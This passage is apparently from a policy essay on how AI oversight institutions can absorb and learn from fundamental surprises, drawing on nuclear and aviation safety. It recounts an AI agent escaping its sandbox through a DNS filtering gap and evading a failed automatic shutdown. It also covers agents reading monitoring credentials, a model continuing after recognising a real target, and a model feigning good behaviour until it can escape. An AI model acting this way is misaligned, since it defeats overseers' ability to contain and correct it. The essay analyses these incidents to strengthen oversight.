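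The plans assume that the plant has lost its normal power and its normal access to cooling water, whether the cause is a flood, an earthquake or something nobody has listed. FLEX built on portable equipment that the commission had required after September 11, 2001, to deal with explosions and fires. But it still relies on planners' choices about which hazards the storage buildings must withstand, and it assumes that staff can reach the connection points.

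AI overseers could write a similar list of functions. The one below is illustrative, in rough order of priority.

| Function | Sign that it is failing | First action, whatever the cause |
|---|---|---|
| People can stop every running copy of a model | A copy keeps running after an order to halt, or nobody knows where all the copies are | Cut the power or network to the machines involved |
| The model reaches only what it has permission to reach | Traffic, payments or messages to an unlisted destination | Disconnect the model from its tools and networks |
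| Overseers have records that the model cannot alter | Gaps in the logs, or a model with access to monitoring credentials | Copy the records elsewhere, and stop relying on recent all-clears |
| Decisions rest on sound evidence | Two independent measures of the same behavior disagree | Suspend decisions that rely on either measure |
| Urgent services keep running | A hospital or utility loses an AI system it depends on | Switch to an older model or to manual work |

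The list would have been somewhat useful in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents read the credentials for a tool that monitored them. That event should have triggered the third row, even if no one had a theory of what the agents wanted.

Nuclear engineers have agreed for decades that fuel must stay cool, but AI overseers have no such settled knowledge, so a fundamental surprise could show that the list is missing a function. Stopping a system is also not always enough. A reactor still needs cooling after shutdown because it initially produces about 6% of its full heat. An AI agent may likewise leave behind code, accounts or copies of itself that keep working after its developer stops it.

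### Pilots who knew what was coming

A procedure is little help if people can use it only when they expect to need it. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 airline pilots three simulated emergencies that are standard in their regular training and tests: an aerodynamic stall, low-level wind shear and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced each emergency in its familiar form and again in less predictable circumstances.

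The pilots responded appropriately and in similar ways when they knew what was coming, but when the same event surprised them, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly. They had practiced the response many times but had rarely had to recognize the problem and choose a response themselves, because they knew both in advance from the training schedule.

Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Twenty pilots practiced handling the same control failures in an unfamiliar type of aircraft, half of them in a predictable way and half in a varied and unpredictable way. All of them then faced a surprise that required them to apply what they had learned. The varied group understood the problem better and performed better, although the two groups did about equally well in control tests and were similarly surprised.

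During training, however, the varied group had taken longer to identify the failures. Better training can therefore look worse while it is going on. A regulator that graded AI companies on how fast they finished their emergency drills would encourage them to hold easy, predictable ones.

Both experiments were small and studied individuals who had minutes to act, whereas institutions may have weeks and must coordinate hundreds of people. Neither involved a fundamental surprise, because Casner's pilots already knew all three emergencies and Landman's surprise test drew on knowledge from the training. The results are good evidence that rehearsed responses can fail even against familiar problems, but only suggestive about problems that nobody understands, where rehearsed responses would presumably do even worse.

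An easy improvement is to hold some drills without announcing when they will happen or what has gone wrong. The automatic safeguards should also fail in some of these drills, as they did at OpenAI in September 2026.

### OpenAI's pause

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent training on a search task should have had access only to a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and used that gap to reach a public chatbot. According to TechSpot, the agent was trying to answer a research question.

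A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed. The run went on for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and introduced new rules, which Fortune (2026) described in August. Under these rules, monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run immediately. The September alert came well within the first limit, but unless somebody had dismissed it as false, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier than it did.

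OpenAI stated in its report on the incident that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch it if it did. The first assumption was false, but the monitoring worked. The run continued because another expectation failed, that a detected escape would promptly lead to a stop.

Besides the run with the known fault, OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again in further tests. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that escaped and planned a new run with changes to improve alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The wider pause apparently came some days after the escape, since Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after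 agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided on it hours after disclosing other incidents on September 25.

The pause illustrates absorption mainly through its breadth. OpenAI halted all comparable work instead of just repairing the filter and carrying on, which allowed for the possibility that the fault was a sign of something larger. But most of that work had apparently continued for several days under the same safety case.

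The changes afterward went beyond the filter. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. If a monitor detects a model reaching the internet, the job stops automatically, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It conceded that the arguments in such documentation cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

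OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Model output also stops if the system goes down, so an unforeseen failure of the controls doesn't leave models running uncontrolled.

The 35 seconds start only after somebody decides to stop. Under the August rules, an alert could take 30 minutes and the decision another 30, so the halt itself would be about 1% of the total time. Automatic stops don't need a person to decide, but they only cover events specified in advance, such as a connection to the internet. When an agent does something that no rule describes, a person still has to decide, and faster switches will not help if that person hesitates.

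OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to pause again. That expectation is sensible, so it matters that each pause is voluntary and that the company loses time while its competitors continue.

### Plans for losing control

Several researchers have proposed ways to prepare for larger emergencies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It reviews earlier response plans from RAND and Apollo Research, and adds a distinction between accidental and adversarial incidents.

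In an accidental incident, people lose control because of how systems interact, for example when many AI agents compete for resources faster than anyone can intervene. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions that people prepare beforehand and can quickly reset, like a trading halt on a stock exchange. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally works against its overseers. He recommends deliberate escalation, from isolating the system to shutting down networks and, at the extreme, power supplies. Overseers must eliminate the threat before they lift these measures, or it may return.

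Responders need to know which kind of incident they are facing, but they may not know this early on. Gruetzemacher's plan does not cover detection or verification, though he argues that a response should still work when both are poor.

His own reasoning suggests that responders can start with a circuit breaker, since cutting the connection between the systems should end an accidental incident. If the trouble reappears by another route, they should treat it as adversarial. If it stops, they still can't be sure it was accidental, because an adversarial system might leave dormant copies and wait. They should therefore restore connections gradually and keep looking for copies even after the incident appears to be over.

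Gruetzemacher also wants society to prepare for the damage containment would cause. Officials will hesitate to shut down a network if hospitals and food suppliers cannot manage without it. Backup power and stores of food and medicine would make a shutdown less harmful, so officials would be more willing to order one in time. These preparations would also help in a storm or a war.

Even a well-prepared company may act at cross-purposes with others. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that company safety policies concentrate on prevention and give little attention to coordinating after it fails. He proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would run in four steps:

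1. An independent panel writes a library of scenarios. One might involve a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further.
2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies each file a plan. It states what would make them act, what they would do and which resources they have committed.
3. The registry looks for gaps, overlaps and conflicts.
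4. Drills and real incidents lead to new scenarios.

Companies might have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. Restricting access to the plans would make them harder for attackers or AI systems to study.

A registry of scenarios covers only the events someone thought to list. Its plans may still be useful for an unlisted event, because a phone number, a promise of spare computing power or a tested way to disconnect a data center works whatever the cause. The panel could make the plans useful for more events by leaving the cause out of some scenarios. For example, a developer might have to plan for a week in which three companies' models behave strangely in the same way and nobody knows why.

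International health law already has a rule of this kind. The International Health Regulations, which Mengesha cites for their reporting deadlines, also cover events of unknown cause, so a country has to report a dangerous cluster of illness even if no one has identified the disease yet.

AI companies have reasons to want shared rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on September 9, eleven days before the escape, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and for a law requiring companies to give prompt written notice to organizations whose security their models had broken. But competitors that agree to stop together may get into legal trouble. TechSpot reported that a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, backed by OpenAI's chief executive, had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A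 registry run by a public authority could make emergency coordination easier to defend, particularly if legislators explicitly protected it.

### Spare staff, computing power and authority

Plans need people to carry them out. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one position around the clock takes at least four people, or about five with leave and training. An AI company that wants four investigators on duty at all times therefore needs about 20. Between emergencies, they can do useful work that can be put off when something happens, much as intensive care staff know which patients they can move if they need a bed. A small regulator cannot afford such a team, but several regulators could agree to lend one another specialists.

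Computing power may be the easiest reserve for a developer to find, because a pause in training frees a great deal of it. Investigators may need it to repeat old evaluations with a new test, or to collect the rare cases in which a model does not suspect it is being tested. Some of the reserve should be on a separate network with separate passwords, because investigators cannot trust the company's main machines if an agent has compromised them. Regulators have no training runs to pause, so they would have to arrange access to computing power in advance.

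Of the three, authority takes the fewest resources to provide and may be the easiest to overlook. In September, a person at OpenAI acknowledged the alert more than two hours before anyone stopped the run. A company could allow any investigator on duty to halt any job for, say, 72 hours without permission, and require several senior people to agree before it restarts. The investigator would need protection from blame for false alarms, or the power would go unused. This deliberately narrow authority would let investigators gain time but not change the company's rules.

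### Cost and measurement

One objection to general readiness is that it costs money every year and may never be used. Mengesha adds that whoever keeps a reserve pays the full cost while everyone shares the benefit, so companies will tend to keep too little. He also thinks companies prefer to stay vague about what they would do, because that leaves them free to bargain and compete.

Answering part of the objection doesn't require estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented figures, that a team of 20 costs $10 million a year and that each day of paused training costs a company $5 million. The team pays for itself if it shortens pauses by two days a year. OpenAI's two pauses in the summer and fall of 2026 lasted about 25 days in total, so saving two days is plausible. The calculation doesn't apply to a company that would never pause, which would probably pay for a reserve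 only if the law required it.

It is also hard to measure a capacity whose purpose is to deal with the unknown. Woods's answer is to measure how close a system is to saturation, which is possible without knowing what will happen next. For an AI company, the measures could include:

- the share of investigators' time that routine work takes up
- the time from a first signal to a decision, and from the decision to a confirmed stop
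- the share of a model's running copies that staff can locate within an hour
- the number of qualified people working on an unfamiliar problem a day after it appears

Unannounced drills can supply most of these figures. Woods describes operators of digital infrastructure who accept small failures, even at busy times, because the failures show what their teams can do. The operators then review each failure without assigning blame. An AI company could disable its automatic shutdown during a harmless run and time how long people take to notice and stop the run themselves.

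Poor results in drills would be more informative than good ones. A company that takes three hours to stop a run in a drill has little reason to expect to do better when it does not understand what the model is doing. Good results would not prove that a company could absorb a fundamental surprise, and nobody can calculate the probability that it would.

Reserves also tend to disappear. Woods warns that managers under pressure to produce may not see what spare capacity is for, and so may cut it without meaning to weaken safety. For example, an investigator with spare time may seem available to help with the next release. A regulator could set a minimum reserve and require companies to report whenever they fall below it, while allowing them to use it freely in an emergency.

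## Learning the larger lesson

After an emergency, an institution has to decide what to change. The organization theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön distinguished two ways of doing this. In single-loop learning, an organization corrects an error but keeps the goals and assumptions that led to it. In double-loop learning, it changes those too. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat when a room falls below 68 degrees. Double-loop learning would include examining whether 68 was the right setting.

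Suppose an AI company discovers that a dangerous model has passed one of its safety tests. It might add harder questions, which is single-loop learning. It might also ask whether any test of this kind can judge a model that recognizes tests, which is double-loop learning and could force it to discard years of results. Single-loop learning takes less work and is usually the right response to a situational surprise. After a fundamental surprise, though, it leaves the mistaken belief in place, as happened at the hospital, where the larger lesson never got beyond the IT department.

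Argyris and Schön also warned that the principles people profess can differ from the ones they act on. A company can therefore rewrite its safety policy after an incident and keep making decisions the same way.

### A fire at somebody else's plant

An organization can avoid a larger lesson by deciding that the event happened to a different sort of organization. In *Distancing Through Differencing*, Cook and Woods describe a chemical fire at a large factory that made high-technology products. The fire broke out during maintenance on a clean-room machine, and the safety systems shut off the flow of chemicals and put the fire out.

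People at the factory knew about an earlier fire overseas but considered it irrelevant until they had a fire of their own, when it seemed critically important. Cook and Woods call this "distancing through differencing". People focus on the differences, real or imagined, between their own workplace and the one that had the accident, and conclude that they have little to learn. The same distancing then occurred inside the factory, where workers on another shift blamed the fire on their colleagues' lack of skill.

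This organization was well run by almost any standard, so distancing is not just a symptom of bad management. But this is a single case, chosen because a second fire followed, and it can't show how often people dismiss a distant accident and turn out to be right.

The nuclear industry has a longer record. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012) lists three common reactions to an accident abroad: we don't build our reactors that way, we don't operate them that way, and we understand the physics. After Chernobyl in 1986, all three were partly true in the West. The Soviet reactor lacked the robust containment of Western plants, and under some conditions inserting its control rods increased its power.

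Before the Chernobyl accident, the Soviet authorities had missed warnings from other reactors of the same type. An event at the Leningrad plant in 1975 had pointed to design problems, and observations at the Ignalina plant in 1983 had revealed the danger from the control rods. Western operators could learn from these missed warnings even if their own reactors were different. Blandford and May found that all three major nuclear accidents had precursors, often at another site or in another country.

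A useful test is whether the difference between two companies would have interrupted the sequence of events. If one AI company's agent escapes through a flaw in a particular program, a competitor that doesn't use the program avoids that flaw but may still make the same mistake of assuming, without checking, that its test environment is sealed.

Distancing also happens between departments. *Learning from organizational incidents* (Huber, 2009) describes a chemical company with almost no recent incidents. Each unit learned from its own incidents, but the company as a whole did not, and Huber found it ill-equipped for future risks. *The New Look at Error, Safety, and Failure* (Woods and Cook, 1999) suggests checking, after a failure in any organization, whether people propose changes only for somebody else.

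### How a surprise disappears from memory

People also forget how surprised they were. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's estimates. Students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had happened. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, so three of them were given a false one.

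Students who had not been told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The effect did not depend on the reported outcome being true. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% in the uninformed group. Across six versions of the experiment, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

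Students' beliefs about the outcome also changed which facts seemed important to them. The account mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this as highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it much less relevant. An accident investigator is prone to the same bias when deciding which memo was the crucial warning.

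When Fischhoff asked 80 students to disregard the outcome, its estimated probability still rose by 9.2 points.

In a related study, *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later to recall their predictions. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two tasks were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

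As far as the students knew, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance happened. But very few of the events they later remembered thinking unlikely had happened. The past therefore seemed more predictable than it had been, and the students had less reason to change how they made predictions.

The evidence is more mixed than people often suggest when they cite it. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 work. A 2021 study with 890 participants found the bias, but studies in 2024 and 2025 did not. All of these experiments also concern outcomes that participants could already see on a list. After a fundamental surprise, people may even remember considering something that never crossed their minds, but that is an extrapolation.

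If the bias does operate in institutions, it makes the people involved look careless and also protects the institution's beliefs, since an event that "we more or less expected" is no reason to doubt them. Fischhoff argued that people who underestimate past surprises test their own theories very weakly.

### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island involved both a warning from another plant and a dispute over whom to blame. It developed as follows:

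1. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds, but its fuel went on producing heat.
2. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again almost immediately. It stuck open, and cooling water escaped.
3. A light in the control room went out, which the operators took to mean that the valve had closed. It meant only that the controls had sent the signal to close.
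4. Emergency pumps started adding water. A gauge showed a high water level, so the operators reduced the flow for fear of overfilling the system.
5. Nobody closed a backup valve until about 6:20. By then the reactor had lost much of its cooling water, and about half of the core eventually melted.

The gauge accurately measured the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. Operators were trained to treat that level as a guide to how much water the whole system held. But with the relief valve at the top of the tank stuck open, steam forming elsewhere pushed water up into the tank while the reactor was running dry. The accident showed that the main indicator didn't always mean what operators had been taught, much as an AI model's test score becomes less reliable when the model recognizes the test.

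Operators at Davis-Besse in Ohio had revealed this problem eighteen months earlier, when they made the same mistake with a reactor by the same designer, Babcock & Wilcox.

| | Davis-Besse, September 1977 | Three Mile Island, March 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power at the start | 9% | 97% |
| Relief valve | Stuck open | Stuck open |
| Response to the high water level | Operators cut back the emergency water | Operators cut back the emergency water |
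| Time until someone closed the backup valve | About 20 minutes | About 2 hours and 20 minutes |
| Damage to the core | None | About half of it melted |

In February 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same response at higher power could uncover the core, and he proposed new instructions for operators. A colleague's question about the proposal went unresolved, and the company had still not sent the instructions to its customers when the accident happened. The low power at Davis-Besse limited the damage, but it did not explain why the operators misread the gauge.

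If the operators at Three Mile Island had left the emergency pumps running, the core would probably have stayed covered. "Operator error" was therefore an accurate but incomplete explanation, as hardware failure was in the hospital case.

Two inquiries went further. President Carter appointed a commission of outsiders under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators' actions had turned a fault into a serious accident, but it traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, control room design and the failure to pass on earlier experience. The same relief valve had failed eleven other times, and the industry had not shared what it knew about those failures.

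The commission also criticized how the industry and its regulator thought about safety. According to Blandford and May, many utility managers had seen a nuclear plant as just another power station. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had written so many rules that operators could believe a plant was completely safe if it met them. This was a belief about oversight itself, which retraining the operators would not have corrected.

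The NRC commissioned its own inquiry under an outside lawyer, Mitchell Rogovin, who disputed that operator error was a major contributor. He blamed training, procedures, misleading instruments and a lack of diagnostic skill throughout the site's management. Blandford and May thought this went too far, since some of the operators' actions clearly contributed.

In response, the NRC required better training, symptom-based emergency procedures and reviews of control rooms, and set up an office to study operating experience from every plant. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which rates plants and spreads lessons among them. INPO works with ordinary staff, managers and senior executives. Insurers use its ratings to set premiums, so utilities have a financial reason to take it seriously.

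Woods and colleagues thought the industry had settled for local fixes despite these improvements, and they pointed to later incidents with similar causes, including one at Davis-Besse in 1985. Blandford and May presented INPO as a success. Both views seem partly right. The industry stopped treating an accident at one plant as irrelevant to the others, which was double-loop learning, but it was slower to stop seeing operators as the weak component of a technical system.

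Carter did not adopt the Kemeny Commission's most radical proposal, which was to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. He kept the commissioners and gave their chairman more power. This isn't necessarily a failure to learn, since Blandford and May noted that there is no consensus on which structure works better.

### The American review after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power needed to cool the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave six of its staff 90 days to consider what the United States should learn. They concluded that American plants posed no imminent risk and were unlikely to have a similar accident. But the first of their 12 recommendations, published that July, was to rebuild the structure of the NRC's rules.

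American nuclear plants must withstand a defined set of accidents, known as the design basis. The NRC had added requirements for worse events one at a time, often after something had gone wrong, and had left some precautions to voluntary industry programs. The task force called the result a patchwork. It wanted a "logical, systematic, and coherent" approach, including a recognized category of requirements for events beyond the design basis.

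The recommendation then shrank in stages:

- In August 2011 the commissioners separated it from the other 11 recommendations and gave the staff 18 months to produce options.
- In December 2013 the staff proposed three limited changes instead of a rebuilding. They were a category for events beyond the design basis, a policy on defense in depth (the use of several independent layers of protection), and clearer treatment of voluntary industry programs.
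- In May 2014 the commissioners rejected the first two changes, closed the recommendation and referred its aims to a longer-term project on managing risk.
- In March 2016 they accepted the staff's advice to keep the existing approach, which ended that project's search for an overarching policy.

The reasons were mainly practical. The task force itself had found no urgent danger, and the NRC had already ordered specific improvements, including the portable equipment of the FLEX program. The staff eventually concluded that the existing approach was adequate and that a general overhaul was not worth its cost.

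The specific improvements were more successful, though not completely. In January 2019 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a permanent rule on equipment for extreme events, but the majority removed a proposed requirement that plants prepare this equipment for the floods and earthquakes in their newly updated hazard estimates. Blandford and May had seen a similar pattern across the industry, where changes that also made plants run more efficiently, such as standardized procedures, were more common than immediate spending to protect against an uncertain disaster.

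This was not a plain case of the fundamental surprise error. The NRC wrote the larger lesson down, considered it for almost five years and openly rejected it. FLEX addressed part of it by preparing plants for a loss of power from any cause. The rejection may have been correct, since nobody had shown that a tidier set of rules would have made plants safer. But the NRC did not rigorously test the belief in question. Each specific fix made the larger change seem less necessary, just as the hospital's good improvisation had made the underlying cause seem less important.

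### What an inquiry needs

These cases suggest four features of an inquiry that could reach an institution's framework.

An inquiry into a system's basic assumptions benefits from independence, because the people who run the system have the most to lose if those assumptions are wrong. The Kemeny Commission could criticize the NRC's attitudes because its members did not work there. The Fukushima task force is a partial counterexample, since insiders made the most far-reaching recommendation. Insiders also know where to look, so an independent inquiry needs some of them as witnesses or technical staff.

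**An inquiry's remit has to cover the regulator.** If Kemeny had been allowed to examine only the plant, he could hardly have looked beyond its operators and managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board looked beyond even NASA and traced the loss of the shuttle partly to national policy after the Cold War, when the agency kept its ambitious plans but could no longer get budget increases. An AI inquiry would similarly have to be free to examine the law, the evaluators and the commercial pressure on a developer.

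Within a day or two of the event, investigators should collect forecasts, risk assessments and messages from before it. They should also ask people separately what they had expected and how sure they had been, before anyone circulates an explanation. A study of students' predictions about Nixon's trips suggests that memories of expectations get worse with time, but the students' recollections were already biased after two weeks, so documents from before the event deserve more weight than any interview.

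Investigators should publish a record of the explanations they rejected, with the evidence against each one and what would make them reopen it. They should do the same for earlier incidents that somebody dismissed as different. An entry for Davis-Besse might have read "not relevant, because the reactor was at 9% power". A reader could then have asked whether the power level had anything to do with the gauge.

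These features make a broken framework harder to overlook, but they don't ensure that anyone will repair it. The Fukushima case shows that a good diagnosis can have little effect. Nobody has compared inquiries with and without these features to see which lead to more learning.

Anthropic met some of these conditions in its 2026 review of three incidents in which Claude models entered real organizations' systems during its cybersecurity tests. It avoided distancing by searching its own records after OpenAI's disclosure, when it could have replied that its test environments were set up differently.

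Anthropic was investigating its own tests, so the review was not independent in the way the Kemeny Commission was. Its scope was also necessarily limited. A company can change its own test environments and its arrangements with a testing firm, but only an inquiry with a wider remit can ask why it was unclear whether EU law applied to models still being tested.

It did have one excellent record of what people had expected, which was the instruction telling the models that they had no internet access. Somebody wrote the instruction before the incidents, so hindsight cannot have altered it, and it shows which belief failed. It doesn't show how confident the staff were or whether anyone had doubts.

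The review did best on alternative explanations. Anthropic favored an operational failure over an alignment failure, but it also reported that its oldest model had carried on after recognizing a real target, which outsiders can use to argue for an alignment failure. An obvious next step would be to list every other test that depends on an unverified statement about its environment, and check each one.

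### Surviving the first event

The most serious objection is that an institution can learn only from a disaster it survives. Nuclear regulators had decades to learn from the Three Mile Island accident. If an AI system caused a global catastrophe or permanently escaped human control, there might be no inquiry, or no one able to act on its findings.

The objection is correct about an event of that kind, but institutions can also learn from smaller events that come before it. Suppose a mistaken belief produces a series of incidents, and one in ten (an invented figure) is too severe to recover from. After each of the others, the institution has some chance of drawing the larger lesson and correcting the belief.

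| Chance of learning from a survivable incident | Chance of correcting the belief before a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 60% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

For example, if an institution has a 20% chance of learning from a small incident, each incident has an 18% chance (0.9 × 0.2) of leading to a correction and a 10% chance of being the catastrophe. The correction comes first with probability 18/(18 + 10), or 64%. An institution that gets better at learning from small incidents can greatly reduce its risk of catastrophe, but even one that always learns has a 10% chance that the first incident is the catastrophe.

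The calculation assumes that incidents of different severity arrive in random order. With AI, smaller incidents may be more likely to come first, because early failures tend to involve weaker systems that can do less damage. But a model that intended to escape control might behave well until it expected to succeed, leaving overseers no small incidents to learn from. To guard against that danger, they have to rely on deliberate experiments, independent safeguards and limits on what a model can access. Inquiries remain useful for the many failures that do give warning.

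### Overhauling sound rules

An institution that takes fundamental surprise seriously may also make the opposite mistake and discard good rules after a local fault. Hindsight encourages this. In Fischhoff's experiments, the less likely an outcome had seemed beforehand, the more a report of it shifted people's estimates of its likelihood. A freak accident can therefore make a sound system look as if it had been bound to fail. Woods and colleagues pointed out that good decisions sometimes end badly when uncertainty is unavoidable.

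An overhaul can also do harm. Some existing rules may have worked so well that nobody remembers the accidents they prevent. Woods and colleagues observed that organizations often respond to incidents by adding rules and procedures, which makes the next investigation more likely to find that someone broke one. The Kemeny Commission found that a mass of requirements could give operators a false sense of safety. A reform that adds more rules could therefore strengthen the false confidence it was meant to correct.

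An inquiry must be free to conclude that the framework is sound, and it should test the belief it suspects is false before recommending wholesale change. If the belief is false, it should also cause trouble outside the place where the accident happened. Suppose an AI company finds that an error in its scoring software gave one safety test the wrong score. The company can rescore a sample of its other tests by hand and run some of them under conditions that the model is unlikely to recognize as a test. If the other scores hold up, the company should fix the software and keep its rules.

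## Who may declare the framework broken and change it

If an inquiry finds that an institution's basic beliefs are wrong, somebody needs the authority to change the rules that depend on them. Deciding who should have that authority is difficult because a rule that is hard to change stays in force after a fundamental surprise has refuted the belief behind it, but a company that can easily change its own rule may abandon it the first time the rule delays an important release.

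California nearly adopted a rule that was too rigid. SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock (2026) note in *Radical Optionality* that this limit made sense when the legislature passed the bill. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. The legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to lower the limit.

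Anthropic's safety policy shows the opposite problem, since it dropped the company's original commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Stelling and colleagues found that other developers had also weakened some commitments without clearly justifying the change. Anthropic did give a reason, and it may be a good one, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive.

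### Should rules provide for their own revision?

The argument for writing a revision procedure into the rules has five steps:

1. Some belief behind the rules will turn out to be false, and nobody knows in advance which one.
2. Rules that depend on a false belief can do harm while they remain in force.
3. The ordinary way of changing them takes too long.
4. A procedure agreed on beforehand works better than one that people improvise in an emergency.
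5. Rules with such a procedure still bind the companies they restrain.

The events of 2025 and 2026 support the claim that some belief underlying the framework will fail. But that claim also supports a different remedy, writing rules loose enough to survive the failure. Winter and Bullock describe "management-based" regulation, in which the law requires companies to reduce a risk but lets them choose how. Such a rule seldom needs amending, though the company largely decides how much reduction is enough.

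Some outdated rules do more harm than others. Winter and Bullock mention a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. A law that no longer applies to much does little harm, but a safety test that models can recognize is worse because people go on trusting the results.

Ordinary lawmaking is slow. In 2023, Congress passed only 27 bills that became law. Legislatures can act quickly after a disaster, but hindsight bias is strongest then, and they have little time to find out which belief was wrong.

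The advantage of agreeing on a procedure beforehand is more doubtful. People who write a revision procedure decide what it may revise based on the beliefs they hold at the time. For example, the EU AI Act lets the European AI Office largely decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", but the Act itself makes the model, rather than the company, the unit of regulation. Winter and Bullock report that this choice has already caused confusion, because it is often unclear whether modifying a model creates a new one. The AI Office can correct a wrong number, but it cannot change the unit of regulation. Such procedures therefore handle situational surprises much better than fundamental ones.

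Whether revisable rules still bind depends on who can revise them. A company can lobby a regulator for weaker rules, but it can rewrite its own rules without anyone's approval. So the argument holds only if it also requires that a company cannot unilaterally loosen the rules that restrain it.

### Existing powers of revision

Current rules mostly do not meet that condition. The table compares the EU's power to change a threshold, the two kinds of review in California's SB 53, and two company safety policies.

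| Rule | Who can start a change | On what evidence | How fast | Can it loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | European Commission | Technological developments, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware | Usually three to six months after the Commission adopts the change | Yes |
| SB 53: which developers the law covers | California's Department of Technology recommends, the legislature decides | Technological developments, scientific literature and recognized standards | A yearly recommendation, then a new law | Yes |
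| SB 53: each company's safety policy | The company | Its own judgment, with a published justification for any material change | At once, with publication within 30 days | Yes |
| OpenAI's policy | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Its own judgment | At once, with a review at least once a year | Yes |
| Anthropic's policy | Executives and the board | Its own judgment | At once; the policy went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026 | Yes |

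The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. If the Commission changes that number, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Of the powers in the table, the alert comes closest to a formal way for outsiders to declare that the rules have a gap. But the panel can raise an alert only about a model, and it has no similar way to report that the Act relies on a mistaken belief.

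SB 53 requires a company to review its published policy every year and lets the state fine a company that breaks it. A company that expects to break a promise therefore has a reason to amend the policy first. It must then explain the change, which may embarrass it, but the law does not require anyone to accept the explanation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's policy is most specific about when the company may loosen its requirements. It may do so if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

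*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares four prominent sets of AI rules: the EU AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and President Biden's 2023 executive order. Each could be changed, but none specified what information should prompt a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before adding a use of AI to its high-risk list or removing one. Rules can also change because of an election, regardless of the evidence about AI, as when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

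Kolt and colleagues do not think this vagueness is necessarily a defect, because a detailed list of triggers would cover only the events its drafters foresaw. That is a good reason not to restrict the evidence a regulator may act on. But if no particular evidence requires the regulator to act, it can ignore any evidence, and nobody can point to the moment when it should have acted.

### Radical optionality

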